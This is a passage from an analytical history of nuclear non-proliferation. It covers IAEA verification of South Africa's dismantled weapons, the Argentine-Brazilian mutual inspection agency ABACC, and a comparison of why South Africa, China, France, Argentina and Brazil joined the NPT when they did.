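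They also had to allow for the plant's faults. An accident in August 1979 stopped the plant from making enriched uranium until July 1981. At other times, chemical reactions inside the plant used up some of the uranium. If the inspectors had ignored these losses, they would have overestimated the output and concluded that South Africa was hiding the difference. Hooper believes the inspectors would have had no chance of working this out without the South African scientists who had worked on the problem and explained it to them.

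Hooper estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced before learning how much South Africa had declared. The order mattered because the estimate involved judgements about losses, and an inspector who already knew the declared amount might have adjusted them to match it.

South Africa could in theory have forged the records. The inspectors took samples of the paper and ink to specialists in several countries, including the FBI, and all of them arrived at the same dates. Hooper also came to recognise the habits of individual operators, which would have been hard to fake over fifteen years. The electricity figures also matched the production records.

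The plant could also have made more weapons-grade uranium than its running time suggested if it had started with partly enriched uranium. South Africa had imported some in 1981 without safeguards. The inspectors analysed samples and found no evidence that this uranium had gone into the enrichment plants.

IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) presented the findings that September, after 22 inspection missions and more than 150 inspections of individual sites. Further study of the Y-Plant's records had substantially reduced the discrepancy, though the report gave no figure for the reduction. The inspectors considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with its feed, and that the amounts of highly enriched uranium it could have produced were "consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report".

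The second enrichment plant took longer to check. According to Von Baeckmann and colleagues, the team modelled the plant's operation day by day and found that, for one period, the operating records showed much more uranium-235 going into the waste than the accounts did. The accountants had used assumed values instead of measured ones. Samples from the stored waste confirmed the operating records, and correcting the accounts resolved most of the discrepancy.

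### The bombs and the test shafts

After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA also had to check that the weapons were gone. This was unfamiliar work because very few of its staff know how to build a bomb. One of them was Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), he estimates that the weapons investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, while reconciling the uranium figures took hundreds.

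Armscor's dismantling records were detailed enough for the inspectors to compare the uranium in each bomb with the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts. The inspectors concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for the weapons had come back and was under safeguards from the day the agreement took effect.

For the other parts, the inspectors had short handwritten lists of what workers had removed from the bombs, and log books recording how Armscor had built each one. They compared the lists with the log books and the identification numbers on the surviving parts, and found that they matched. The papers were in Afrikaans, which Perricos could not read, so a Norwegian colleague who had lived in a Dutch-speaking area helped him. The two spent about four days in a vault checking the papers.

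The records were incomplete. Nobody had documented the dismantling of the first device, built for an underground test, or of the earlier experimental models. There were also no records of how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used, because officials had treated it as ordinary metal, but neither material could have served as the core of a South African bomb.

The inspectors then recommended destroying most of what they had examined. They wanted the remaining parts altered so that nobody could measure their critical dimensions, and so that repairing them would be no quicker than building new ones. They asked South Africa to keep the records for three months in case of further questions, then destroy them. Perricos remembers lorries taking the papers into the desert, where the team burned them. The destruction made it harder for anyone to copy the bombs, but also harder to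 check the inspectors' work.

South Africa also had to make its Kalahari test shafts unusable. The agency and South Africa agreed that reopening them should cost more than digging new ones. The plan was to fill them with sand and concrete, but the first attempt failed because the sand trapped air below it, which then blew sand out of the top of the shaft. Hooper was there to observe. Workers finished the job in the last week of July 1993.

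### What made the check work, and its limits

The inspectors were fortunate that a single plant had made all of South Africa's weapons-grade uranium and that its managers had kept their records for much longer than the rules required. Those records would have been much less useful if there had been another plant the inspectors did not know about, so they checked for undeclared sites, partly using information from other governments. South Africa let them visit every place they asked to see, including some it had not listed.

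Kelley says the inspectors could not, by agreement, investigate the weapons programme's foreign suppliers or the military systems for delivering the bombs. South Africa had been under sanctions, and naming suppliers could have led to prosecutions. In 1992 it had also withheld the shipping documents for some of its uranium imports.

These restrictions did not prevent the inspectors from accounting for the uranium, but they left de Klerk's denial of foreign help untested. The 1993 report mentions that the Atomic Energy Corporation received some tritium in 1977 but does not name the supplier. South African officials told the team that none of it had gone into weapons work and that it was eventually used to make luminous lights.

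The late admission also made some people trust South Africa less. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported in 1994 that the ANC had welcomed the disclosure but remained suspicious. North Korea, which was resisting the agency's demands at the time, accused the agency and the United States of double standards, according to India Environment Portal's *US, IAEA flayed for double standards*. Stumpf complained that South Africa had faced unnecessary international pressure during the completeness check, and that this pressure might have derailed the process in other circumstances. But some of that pressure was predictable, because South Africa had declared hundreds of kilograms of bomb material without explaining it.

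Von Baeckmann and colleagues concluded in 1995 that there was no reason to think the original inventory was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme survived. They acknowledged that some uncertainty remained, as it always does when a large nuclear programme comes under safeguards for the first time.

The agency continued to monitor some of the old weapons equipment until 2004. It did not issue its standard conclusion that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for until 2010. Measuring some of the waste took until 2012, partly because it was in thousands of drums on a hillside full of snakes. Kelley regards this as an accounting problem, not a sign that the weapons programme might return.

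Kelley is more worried about how little the agency learned from the work. It lost its files on the day-to-day inspections in South Africa in the late 1990s. Some of them turned up in 2008, and the agency shredded them.

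## Argentina and Brazil: inspecting each other first

South Africa opened all its nuclear plants to inspectors only after it had joined the NPT, but Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections first. In 1991, while both still rejected the treaty, they agreed to inspect each other's plants and then to let the IAEA inspect them as well. When Argentina joined in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998, the treaty required almost nothing new of them.

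Neither country had a bomb to give up, but each was enriching uranium in a plant closed to foreign inspectors and claimed the right to set off nuclear explosions. Each had also regarded the other as its main rival since independence.

### Why both stayed outside

Argentina and Brazil inherited their rivalry from the Spanish and Portuguese empires and fought their only direct war in the 1820s. In the 1950s the rivalry spread to nuclear technology, where Argentina moved first and Brazil tried to catch up. Carasales (1995), an Argentine ambassador who knew many of the negotiators, writes in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* that the countries competed mostly to keep pace with each other and much less out of fear of attack. The IAEA reserved a seat on its board for the most advanced nuclear country in each region, and the two took turns because nobody could settle which of them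 was more advanced.

Both governments resented the NPT for the reasons the other holdouts gave. They were almost as wary of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that makes Latin America a zone free of nuclear weapons. Argentina signed it but did not ratify it. Brazil ratified it on the condition that it would not take effect for Brazil until every country in the region and the outside powers concerned had joined. Cuba had not signed, so the delay could last indefinitely. The two governments said they did not object to the treaty's purpose, but they disliked its special inspections, which they feared would expose commercial and technical secrets. As the most advanced countries in the region, they expected to receive most of the inspectors.

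Argentina and Brazil read the Treaty of Tlatelolco as allowing the peaceful nuclear explosions that the NPT banned. A government that reserved this right could do most of the work on a bomb without breaking a promise. In November 1984 a secret paper of Brazil's National Security Council listed the production of nuclear explosives, for peaceful purposes, among the aims of the country's undeclared nuclear work. General Venturini, who had signed it, said in 1995 that he had meant uses such as opening a canal. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) is the source for this account. All three took part in later events, Goldemberg as Brazil's science secretary in the early 1990s and the other two as officials of the joint inspection agency.

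Both countries built their own enrichment plants, and kept inspectors out of them, largely because foreign suppliers had proved unreliable. In 1975 Brazil ordered eight power reactors from West Germany, at a planned cost of $10 billion, along with the means to enrich uranium and extract plutonium. It accepted unusually strict safeguards on the whole deal, including the technical information. The United States still objected and vetoed the sale of centrifuges, so the Germans offered an untested enrichment process instead. The Carter administration also cancelled the guarantee of fuel for Angra I, a reactor Brazil had bought from the American company Westinghouse. After this, Brazilian officers had reason to conclude that accepting inspections had gained them nothing.

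Brazil's army, navy and air force then each started a programme without safeguards. The army planned a graphite reactor suited to making plutonium, the air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers, and the navy, the only one to succeed, worked on centrifuges, officially to fuel a submarine. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015), which draws on newly released documents and interviews, attributes this division to rivalry over tight budgets rather than to any grand plan.

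Argentina had a similar quarrel with Washington in the 1970s, when it wanted to buy a third power reactor and a heavy-water plant without accepting full-scope safeguards. It built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium.

Goldemberg and his co-authors find no evidence that either country ever had a nuclear weapons programme. Spektor reports much the same about Argentina. Brazil's record is more ambiguous. President Ernesto Geisel told his National Security Council that the government did not intend to build the bomb but "we should leave the option open", and the air force dug a shaft at a base in the Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that looked made for a nuclear test. Spektor finds that some officers wanted weapons one day but never dominated policy, and that the navy, which won the struggle for money and authority, argued against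 them. By listing explosives among its goals and digging what looked like a test shaft, the air force had at least begun to prepare for a bomb, but it was still a long way from having one because the work had only reached low levels of enrichment.

### The generals settle a river dispute

Argentina and Brazil had to reach an agreement about the Paraná river before they could cooperate on nuclear matters. The river flows from Brazil into Argentina, and in the 1970s Brazil was building a huge dam at Itaipu while Argentina planned one downstream at Corpus. The height of each dam affected how much power the other could generate. In 1979 the two countries' military governments settled the matter in an agreement with Paraguay, which shares that stretch of the river.

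In May 1980 General João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina in more than forty years. On 17 May he and General Jorge Videla signed an agreement to cooperate on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to exchange information, materials and products. The agreement was important because the two countries were rivals. Argentina had about twenty such agreements with other countries, and this one did not require either side to renounce anything.

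By then, Argentina and Brazil both resented the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the exporting countries that had drawn up the London guidelines, and both tried to join it or weaken its control over them. To do this, their diplomats, officers and scientists had to exchange information and agree on positions. According to Spektor, the generals saw nuclear cooperation as a way to protect both countries from American policy, and the foreign ministries believed that if the two countries could show they were not in an arms race with each other, other governments would put less pressure on them to join the NPT.

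The next few years brought little progress. Argentina lost a war with Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and both military governments were preparing to hand over power. But in 1983 Argentina told Brazil that it had succeeded in enriching uranium before it told the public, and in 1987 Brazil did the same in a personal letter from its president.

### The presidents visit the secret plants

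Raúl Alfonsín took office as Argentina's elected president in December 1983, and José Sarney became Brazil's first civilian president in two decades in March 1985. That November they met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, where they began a programme of economic integration and issued a joint declaration that their countries' nuclear programmes were exclusively peaceful.

The declaration also created a joint working group on nuclear policy, which the presidents put under the two foreign ministries rather than the nuclear agencies. Carasales considers this one of the main reasons for its success, since the diplomats were most aware of how isolation was hurting their countries. He was a diplomat himself, but the point is sensible, because the nuclear agencies would have had to open up their own plants.

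In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had never opened to outsiders. In April 1988 Sarney showed Alfonsín the navy's centrifuge plant at Iperó, near São Paulo, and that November Sarney visited the nuclear centre at Ezeiza, outside Buenos Aires. They signed another declaration after each visit. The technicians who came with them could learn something about the equipment from a tour, but not how much uranium a plant had enriched or where that uranium had gone. Carasales points out that until 1989 no document the two countries signed contained the word "inspection". Neither country would yet have accepted inspectors from the other.

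The presidents also used the visits to assert their authority over their own armed forces, despite objections from some officers. Civilian control of the military was a real problem in Brazil. The press reported the shaft at Cachimbo in August 1986, and the Brazilian government denied its purpose until 1990. Brazil never officially told Argentina about the site, but the Argentines knew about it and decided not to let it stop the talks. Argentine officials had good reason not to panic, because they also knew how small and scattered Brazil's secret work was.

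### Was it democracy?

The traditional explanation of the rapprochement is that two rivals feared each other's nuclear programmes and made peace when elected civilians replaced the generals. In this account, Alfonsín wanted international commitments that would help him control the armed forces, and Argentina, bankrupt and defeated in war, needed to bind a stronger Brazil to an agreement while it still could. Spektor contrasts this with another school, which holds that neither country seriously feared an attack by the other and that shared resentment of the non-proliferation rules brought them together while the generals still ruled.

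The released documents favour the second explanation of how cooperation started. Military governments settled the river dispute and signed the 1980 agreement. Nuclear scientists from the two countries had been in contact for years, and many had trained together in Europe and the United States. Interviews in *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) give this explanation some support. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine director of the joint agency, told Dunlap that engineers and technicians learned to trust each other first and that political leaders followed.

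Spektor perhaps plays down the fear a little too much. In 1981 a Brazilian security study, meant to give the government time to respond, warned that Argentina could build a nuclear device sooner than Brazil. But the next year Brazilian agents in Buenos Aires reported that Argentina was not building a bomb. The two governments watched each other closely and were mostly reassured by what they saw.

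Shared resentment of inspections also cannot explain why the two countries eventually accepted them. The generals had cooperated to keep inspectors out, but elected presidents opened the secret plants to each other, and their successors let in the IAEA. Democracy probably made this easier by weakening the armed forces, especially in Argentina, though Alfonsín and Sarney were in office together for four years without agreeing to any inspections. Money was also an important factor. Both economies were in crisis, with very high inflation, and each government had justified part of its nuclear spending by the need to keep up with its neighbour.

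### Agreeing to be inspected

By 1990 both governments had realised that trusting each other did not reassure anyone else. Foreign experts tended to see the joint declarations as a way to distract attention from two bomb programmes. The United States had Brazil on a list of suspect countries and blocked the sale of fast computers to its state oil company, its space research institute and its universities. Argentina and Brazil had once coped with such restrictions by finding other suppliers or making the equipment themselves, but they now had less money, and suppliers were tightening their rules.

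Carlos Menem succeeded Alfonsín in July 1989, and Fernando Collor de Mello succeeded Sarney in March 1990. Both had promised to defeat inflation and wanted foreign investment. Collor had the military's nuclear work investigated, went to Cachimbo and symbolically closed the shaft there. In September 1990 he told the UN General Assembly that Brazil was giving up nuclear explosions, even peaceful ones.

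On 28 November 1990 Menem and Collor met at Foz do Iguaçu and agreed to create a common system to account for all nuclear material in both countries, with a joint body to run it. They would negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA on that basis, then bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force once its inspection clauses had been amended.

Argentina and Brazil signed their bilateral agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. It commits both countries to use nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes and prohibits them from testing, making, acquiring or possessing nuclear weapons. It also bans peaceful nuclear explosions, on the grounds that "at present no technical distinction can be made" between a peaceful device and a military one. The superpowers had made the same argument in 1968, and Brazil had rejected it. The agreement also created the Brazilian-Argentine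 Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

ABACC, run by Argentina and Brazil, could satisfy those two countries, but the rest of the world had no way of knowing whether its inspections were thorough or whether the partners were covering for each other. Carasales concludes that this is why they also had to bring in the IAEA. On 13 December 1991, with both presidents present in Vienna, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement, usually called the Quadripartite Agreement, that put all the nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards. ABACC has its own legal personality, according to a 2025 United Nations document, so it could sign alongside the governments.

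Carasales writes that the negotiators worked with an "unspoken understanding" that the obligations would be virtually identical to those of the NPT. It had to stay unspoken because both governments still strongly opposed the treaty. They had rejected full-scope safeguards for more than twenty years, but now accepted them in an agreement of their own, which was run partly by their own agency and, unlike the NPT, did not divide the world into nuclear powers and the rest. This made the agreement far easier to defend at home than the NPT.

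### How ABACC works

Each country's nuclear authority keeps accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium, and ABACC checks them. The rules apply to every plant in both countries, and ABACC's inspectors use much the same methods as the IAEA's.

Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian plants, and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. Each government nominates engineers and scientists from its own nuclear sector, and ABACC calls on them for particular missions. During a mission, they may not take instructions from any government. They tend to know more about a plant's technology than a general inspector would, and they have an interest in making sure their neighbour is not building a bomb. But the other country's inspectors will in turn visit the organisations that usually employ them, which might give them a reason to be lenient. The presence of the IAEA limits this risk.

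A commission of four, two from each country, governs the agency. A secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians in Rio de Janeiro plans the work, and the secretary and deputy secretary posts alternate between the two countries every year. Dunlap puts the budget at about $5 million a year, which the two governments split equally. Orpet Peixoto, then a Brazilian director, described the system to Dunlap as "a sort of mini-IAEA". ABACC has no laboratories, so Brazilian samples may go to an Argentine laboratory and Argentine samples to a Brazilian one.

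ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives these figures for the year:

| | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Of which enrichment plants | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Of which unannounced | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check plant designs | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Brazil took up far more of the inspectors' time than Argentina, although it has half as many facilities. Much of that time went to the transfer of spent fuel from the Angra 2 power reactor to dry storage between April and September, which inspectors had to watch almost continuously. The agency had 100 inspectors, 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine, and used 55 of them. It found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections with a pool of 98 inspectors. Marzo (2025), the agency's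 secretary, counts more than 3,500 inspections since the agency began, over 350 of them unannounced.

The IAEA and ABACC share equipment and carry out joint inspections, which ABACC's inspectors coordinate. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024. Goldemberg and colleagues think it is important that the regional agency takes the lead in resolving discrepancies, but acknowledge that this is often difficult. The IAEA still reaches its own conclusions, so a mistake or favour by ABACC would not by itself determine the IAEA's findings.

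Enrichment plants were the hardest to inspect. Inspectors had to be sure that no undeclared work was going on, but the owners did not want them to learn how the machines worked. Some of Brazil's plants were also on military sites, where no inspector had applied safeguards before. Working out the inspection methods took years. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its new plant in Resende, and the IAEA eventually agreed to inspect it without seeing the machines in full. The agency can still check the uranium going in and out.

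### Argentina joins and Brazil waits

The Quadripartite Agreement came into force only in March 1994. Brazil's Congress took far longer than Argentina's to approve it, because an active lobby opposed both it and the Treaty of Tlatelolco as surrenders of national independence. Meanwhile, the members of Tlatelolco had agreed to leave special inspections to the IAEA. Argentina ratified Tlatelolco on 18 January 1994, and the treaty took effect for Brazil on 30 May.

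From then on both countries were committed not to acquire nuclear weapons or carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, and to open all their nuclear material to inspection. Joining the NPT would have added no obligations of substance. Argentina concluded that it might as well join, while Brazil concluded that joining was unnecessary. In May 1994 a Brazilian diplomat said his government was not considering joining.

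Menem's foreign policy explains much of the difference. After about a century of cool relations with the United States, he aligned Argentina closely with Washington, for which non-proliferation was a priority. Argentina scrapped a ballistic missile the Americans objected to, joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that restrict missile exports, in 1993, and entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1994. Argentina had also sold research reactors abroad, and needed a good reputation as a supplier. Congress approved the NPT on 23 December 1994 with only token resistance, and Argentina acceded on 10 February 1995, two months before the conference that would decide whether to make the treaty permanent.

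Carasales denies that American pressure decided the matter but concedes that "some difficult steps were easier to take" because Washington would welcome them. As an Argentine diplomat, he had reason to play down the pressure, but the dates support him on the inspections, since cooperation with Brazil was well under way before Menem took office. They support him less on the treaty, because by 1995 joining brought Argentina little except the approval of other governments.

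Argentina and Brazil could meet the suppliers' conditions without joining the NPT. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition of sale, as France had done the year before, and the Quadripartite Agreement met that condition. The group also accepted Tlatelolco as sufficient commitment from a new member. Brazil could therefore join the missile regime in 1995 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996 while still outside the NPT. The conditions did a lot to persuade Brazil to accept inspections, but after that they gave it no further reason to join the treaty.

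In June 1997, Fernando Henrique Cardoso, Brazil's president since January 1995, asked Congress to approve accession. His government argued, much as Argentina's had, that Brazil had already accepted every duty the treaty would impose, so staying out protected nothing and kept the country under suspicion. It also argued that Brazil could press for disarmament more effectively as a member. Brazil was increasingly isolated as well. The treaty had become permanent in 1995, Argentina had joined, and the only other holdouts were Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan. Remaining in that group did not help Brazil's case for the permanent seat it wanted on the UN Security Council.

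Brazil's Congress approved accession on 2 July 1998 on the understanding that, under Article VI, there would be effective measures to end the nuclear arms race soon and eliminate atomic weapons completely. Brazil acceded on 18 September. Congress's condition had no deadline and no stated consequence if the nuclear powers ignored it, so it did not change Brazil's obligations. It probably made it easier for members of Congress who had attacked the treaty for years to vote for it.

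It also gave later Brazilian governments an argument they could keep making. On 1 May 2026 Brazil told the Review Conference in New York that the main test of any review conference was whether members were prepared to uphold and advance their disarmament commitments.

### What both still refuse

Argentina and Brazil have never accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement the IAEA introduced in 1997 after missing Iraq's secret programme. The protocol gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, including some without nuclear material, so they can check whether a state's declaration is complete. More than 140 countries have an Additional Protocol in force.

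Goldemberg and colleagues argue that the protocol starts from distrust and would turn inspectors into something like intelligence agents. They fear that it would expose technology Brazil has had to develop for itself, including work on its submarine, and that ABACC would lose its purpose if the IAEA took over the search for hidden activity. They consider even the possibility of one country signing alone a serious threat to ABACC. But they concede that ABACC cannot yet rule out undeclared plants. They would like to solve this with less intrusive methods, such as testing for traces of uranium in the environment. That might work, but the sampling would have to include places the two governments have not declared.

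Refusing the additional protocol has had few consequences for Argentina and Brazil. In 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, it accepted a regional inspection system as an interim substitute, which suited both countries. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy had ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. On 5 May 2026 Brazil told the Review Conference that additional protocols were voluntary and that nobody could make them a condition for exercising rights under the treaty.

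If either country signs the protocol alone, it will probably be Argentina, which has less to hide from inspectors because it is not building a nuclear submarine. Costa, in a dissertation at the University of Brasília, finds that after 2000 Brazil concentrated on technological independence and international status while Argentina wanted access to foreign markets, though both still refused the protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor urges Argentina to sign. Argentina is also negotiating a new nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which has long wanted both countries to accept the protocol. Argentina hoped to conclude the agreement before the end of 2026, according to NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026).

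Brazil's submarine raises a separate problem because the NPT does not ban nuclear engines for warships, and the standard safeguards agreement lets a state take naval fuel out of inspection while a vessel is using it. In principle, a state could use this exemption to hide material for a bomb. The Quadripartite Agreement is stricter. Its Article 13 requires Brazil to agree special procedures with the IAEA that apply only while the material is used for propulsion. Goldemberg and colleagues read this to mean that safeguards continue in some form throughout, so that the agency can confirm the fuel is still in the submarine's reactor without learning military secrets.

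According to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024), Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to begin discussing these procedures. Regular talks started in 2022. Nobody has yet used such an arrangement for a submarine, so whatever Brazil gets will set a precedent. Australia has an interest in the outcome because it plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines and needs its own arrangement. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna welcomed Brazil's cooperation with the two agencies and defended every member's right to hold such talks in confidence. Speaking for Japan in November 2025, Shimizu noted that the technical discussions had sped up (*Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2025).

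The talks were still going on in May 2026, when Brazil told the Review Conference that the submarine would carry only conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium. That is somewhat reassuring, since such fuel can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, but Brazil has the plants to enrich it. Remarks by the minister of mines and energy, Alexandre Silveira, in September 2025 were less reassuring. Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons* (2025) reports that he suggested Brazil might one day need nuclear weapons for its defence. Brazil's constitution has allowed only peaceful nuclear activities since 1988, and to acquire such weapons the country would also have to leave or break three treaties.

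The negotiators have time because the submarine is far behind schedule. In September 2026, Petrov's *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* reported that it was running thirteen years late and that the navy needed another $194 million a year to finish it. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had visited the navy's centre at Iperó a month earlier and called the submarine an investment in sovereignty (LatinNews, *Brazil's Lula backs nuclear submarine development*, 2026).

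## Which changes explain the timing

By the end of 1991 South Africa had joined the NPT, France and China had announced that they would, and Argentina and Brazil had signed an agreement with inspections as strict as the treaty's. Eighteen months earlier, none of the five had publicly committed to any of these steps. The end of the Cold War does not fully explain the timing. Argentina and Brazil settled their main dispute ten years before the Berlin Wall fell, and two months before the Wall fell, de Klerk told his ministers that South Africa would disarm.

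### What changed in each country

The table gives approximate dates for five changes that might explain why each state joined when it did. The dates for isolation are the roughest, because the harm from isolation usually grows gradually.

| State | Security improved | Government changed | Isolation became costly | Pressure peaked before entry | Practice met the treaty's rules | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
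| South Africa | December 1988 (Angola settlement) | September 1989 (de Klerk) | 1977–86 (IAEA seat lost, then sanctions) | 1986–87 (US sanctions, threat of IAEA suspension) | June 1991 (bombs dismantled) | July 1991 |
| China | Late 1980s (superpower arms cuts) | No | June 1989 (Tiananmen killings) | Mid-1991 (Algerian reactor, tariff votes) | 1997 (export controls), after entry | March 1992 |
| France | 1989–91 (end of the Cold War) | No | 1987–91 (last European Community member outside) | Little at any time | 1978 (export guidelines) | August 1992 |
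| Argentina | 1979–80 (river and nuclear agreements) | December 1983 (Alfonsín), July 1989 (Menem) | About 1990 (economic crisis) | 1990–92 (suppliers' restrictions) | March 1994 (full-scope safeguards) | February 1995 |
| Brazil | 1979–80 (river and nuclear agreements) | March 1985 (Sarney), March 1990 (Collor) | About 1990 (economic crisis) | 1990–92 (suppliers' restrictions) | May 1994 (Tlatelolco in force) | September 1998 |

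All five states had become safer before they joined, but that did not determine when they joined. South Africa joined two and a half years after its settlement with Angola and Cuba, and Brazil joined eighteen years after its generals had made peace with Argentina's. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil probably had to feel safer before they would join, since a government that feels threatened has reason to keep its weapons or the option to build them. Better security mattered less to France and China, which kept their arsenals and so lost no protection by joining.

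Only South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had a change of government before joining, and only they had to give something up. In France, Mitterrand had been president for ten years when he announced the decision. China's leaders in 1991 were largely those who had ordered the killings of 1989. France and China could reverse their positions without new leaders because they had to give up so little. But new leaders did not always act quickly. Alfonsín and Sarney opened their secret plants to each other without accepting any inspections, and Brazil was on its fourth civilian president when it joined.

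Isolation was harming all five countries before they joined, so it looks like the best explanation. But it is also the easiest one to find with hindsight, because almost any government outside a treaty has some complaint about being left out. South Africa was severely isolated for more than ten years before this led it to join.

Outside pressure fits the dates least well. Pressure on South Africa was strongest while P. W. Botha was still building bombs, and France faced hardly any. China is the best case for it, because the votes in Congress came a month before Li Peng's announcement. Medeiros credits American incentives and penalties with a significant part in China's change of policy over twenty years. He also found that their effect depended on three conditions inside China: how far officials accepted the principle at stake, whether the bureaucracy could carry out a commitment, and what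 the leadership wanted from its foreign policy at the time.

All five countries except China were already doing what the treaty would require when they joined. As a recognised nuclear power, China had only loosely defined duties on exports, so it could join and then bring its practice into line five years later.

### A rough test for joining

A simple inequality makes these changes easier to compare. It is a device for this comparison only, not an established formula or a means of predicting dates. A state joins when

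p × R + S > C + I

R is what the state gains from its rivals' restraint, and p is the chance that they will comply. R includes only restraint that the state would not get by staying outside the treaty. S is the standing and access that membership brings, such as the approval of other governments or the right to buy reactors. C is the capability the state gives up, and I is the burden of inspection.

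For France, C and I were close to zero from 1968, so it should have joined as soon as it saw any benefit. By 1976 the Foreign Ministry's planners saw a benefit, because they wanted fewer new nuclear states. France still waited another fifteen years, which makes sense only if S was negative. Refusing the treaty was part of France's claim to be independent of the superpowers. By 1991 there was little superpower control left to resist, and Mitterrand wanted to lead on arms control, so staying out had become an embarrassment.

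S changed sign for China in much the same way. Denouncing the treaty earned China less credit as developing countries joined it, and after 1989 China badly needed other governments' approval. R may also have risen a little, because some Chinese analysts thought the treaty would help keep Japan and Taiwan from getting nuclear weapons.

South Africa had much more to lose, because C included six bombs. Their value fell when the war in Angola ended, but it also depended on the leader, since P. W. Botha still wanted them and F. W. de Klerk considered them a burden. S rose at the same time, because de Klerk's political reforms allowed other governments to reward South Africa. Pretoria asked its neighbours to join too, but R was close to zero because they had no weapons to give up.

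For Argentina and Brazil, most of the terms changed before they decided to join. Each had secured the other's restraint through their 1991 agreement, so the NPT added almost nothing to R. By mid-1994 they had also accepted the treaty's limits and inspections through other agreements, which left only S. Menem wanted Washington's approval, and Argentina joined within a year. Brazil entered the missile and supplier groups without joining the NPT, so it had less to gain from the treaty.

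Most of this depends on S, which nobody can measure, so it would be easy to explain any accession by saying that standing had become more valuable. C and I are better evidence because outsiders can often observe them, at least afterwards. Both fell in South Africa, Argentina and Brazil before those states joined, and both had been low all along in France and China.

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) presents a formal model with a similar structure. Two rivals each decide whether to build the bomb. If neither does, both score 0. If both do, each loses c, the cost of building it. If only one does, it gains z minus c and the other loses z, where z measures the intensity of the rivalry. The nuclear powers offer a reward, a, for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty, d, for staying out.

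Suppose z is 5 and c is 2. If the rival arms, a state that joins loses 5, and a state that stays out and arms loses 2. The reward and penalty together must be worth at least 3 to make joining worthwhile. If the rival has disarmed, joining scores 0 and arming scores 3, so the reward and penalty must again be worth at least 3. In both cases, a + d must be at least z − c, so a state's decision in this model does not depend on what its rival does.

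This result follows from assuming that a government gains exactly as much from being the only one with the bomb as it loses when only its rival has it. Many governments probably care more about preventing a rival's monopoly than about having one of their own. They do give up less by joining when a rival shows restraint, which is why the test should keep p × R. Argentina and Brazil seem to have reasoned this way, since each accepted inspections only when the other did.

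The value of p depends partly on how other members have behaved. Kaplow (2014) argues that an agreement's track record has more influence on whether states comply when the agreement relies on reciprocity.

### Countries that stayed out or left

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, even after the Cold War ended. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes two politicians whose remarks illustrate how countries that joined differed from those that did not. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, said in 1974 that his country would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme if its conventional weapons met its security needs. Pakistan had lost a war to India in 1971, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

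Joining the treaty would have done very little to restrain the rivals these three countries feared. India would have had to disarm to join, while China could remain a member with all its weapons. If Pakistan joined alone, India would remain free to build more weapons. Most of Israel's neighbours had already promised not to build the bomb, so Israel would gain no new promises by joining. Israel also had good reason to doubt the existing promises after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the test's terms, R was close to zero for India and Pakistan, p was low for Israel, and C was high for all three.

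Changes of government do not distinguish India, Israel and Pakistan from the five countries that joined late. Power changed hands several times in all three, and Pakistan moved from military to elected rule in 1988. India and Israel were democracies long before Argentina and Brazil returned to civilian government, yet neither has joined the treaty, so democracy alone is not enough to bring a state in.

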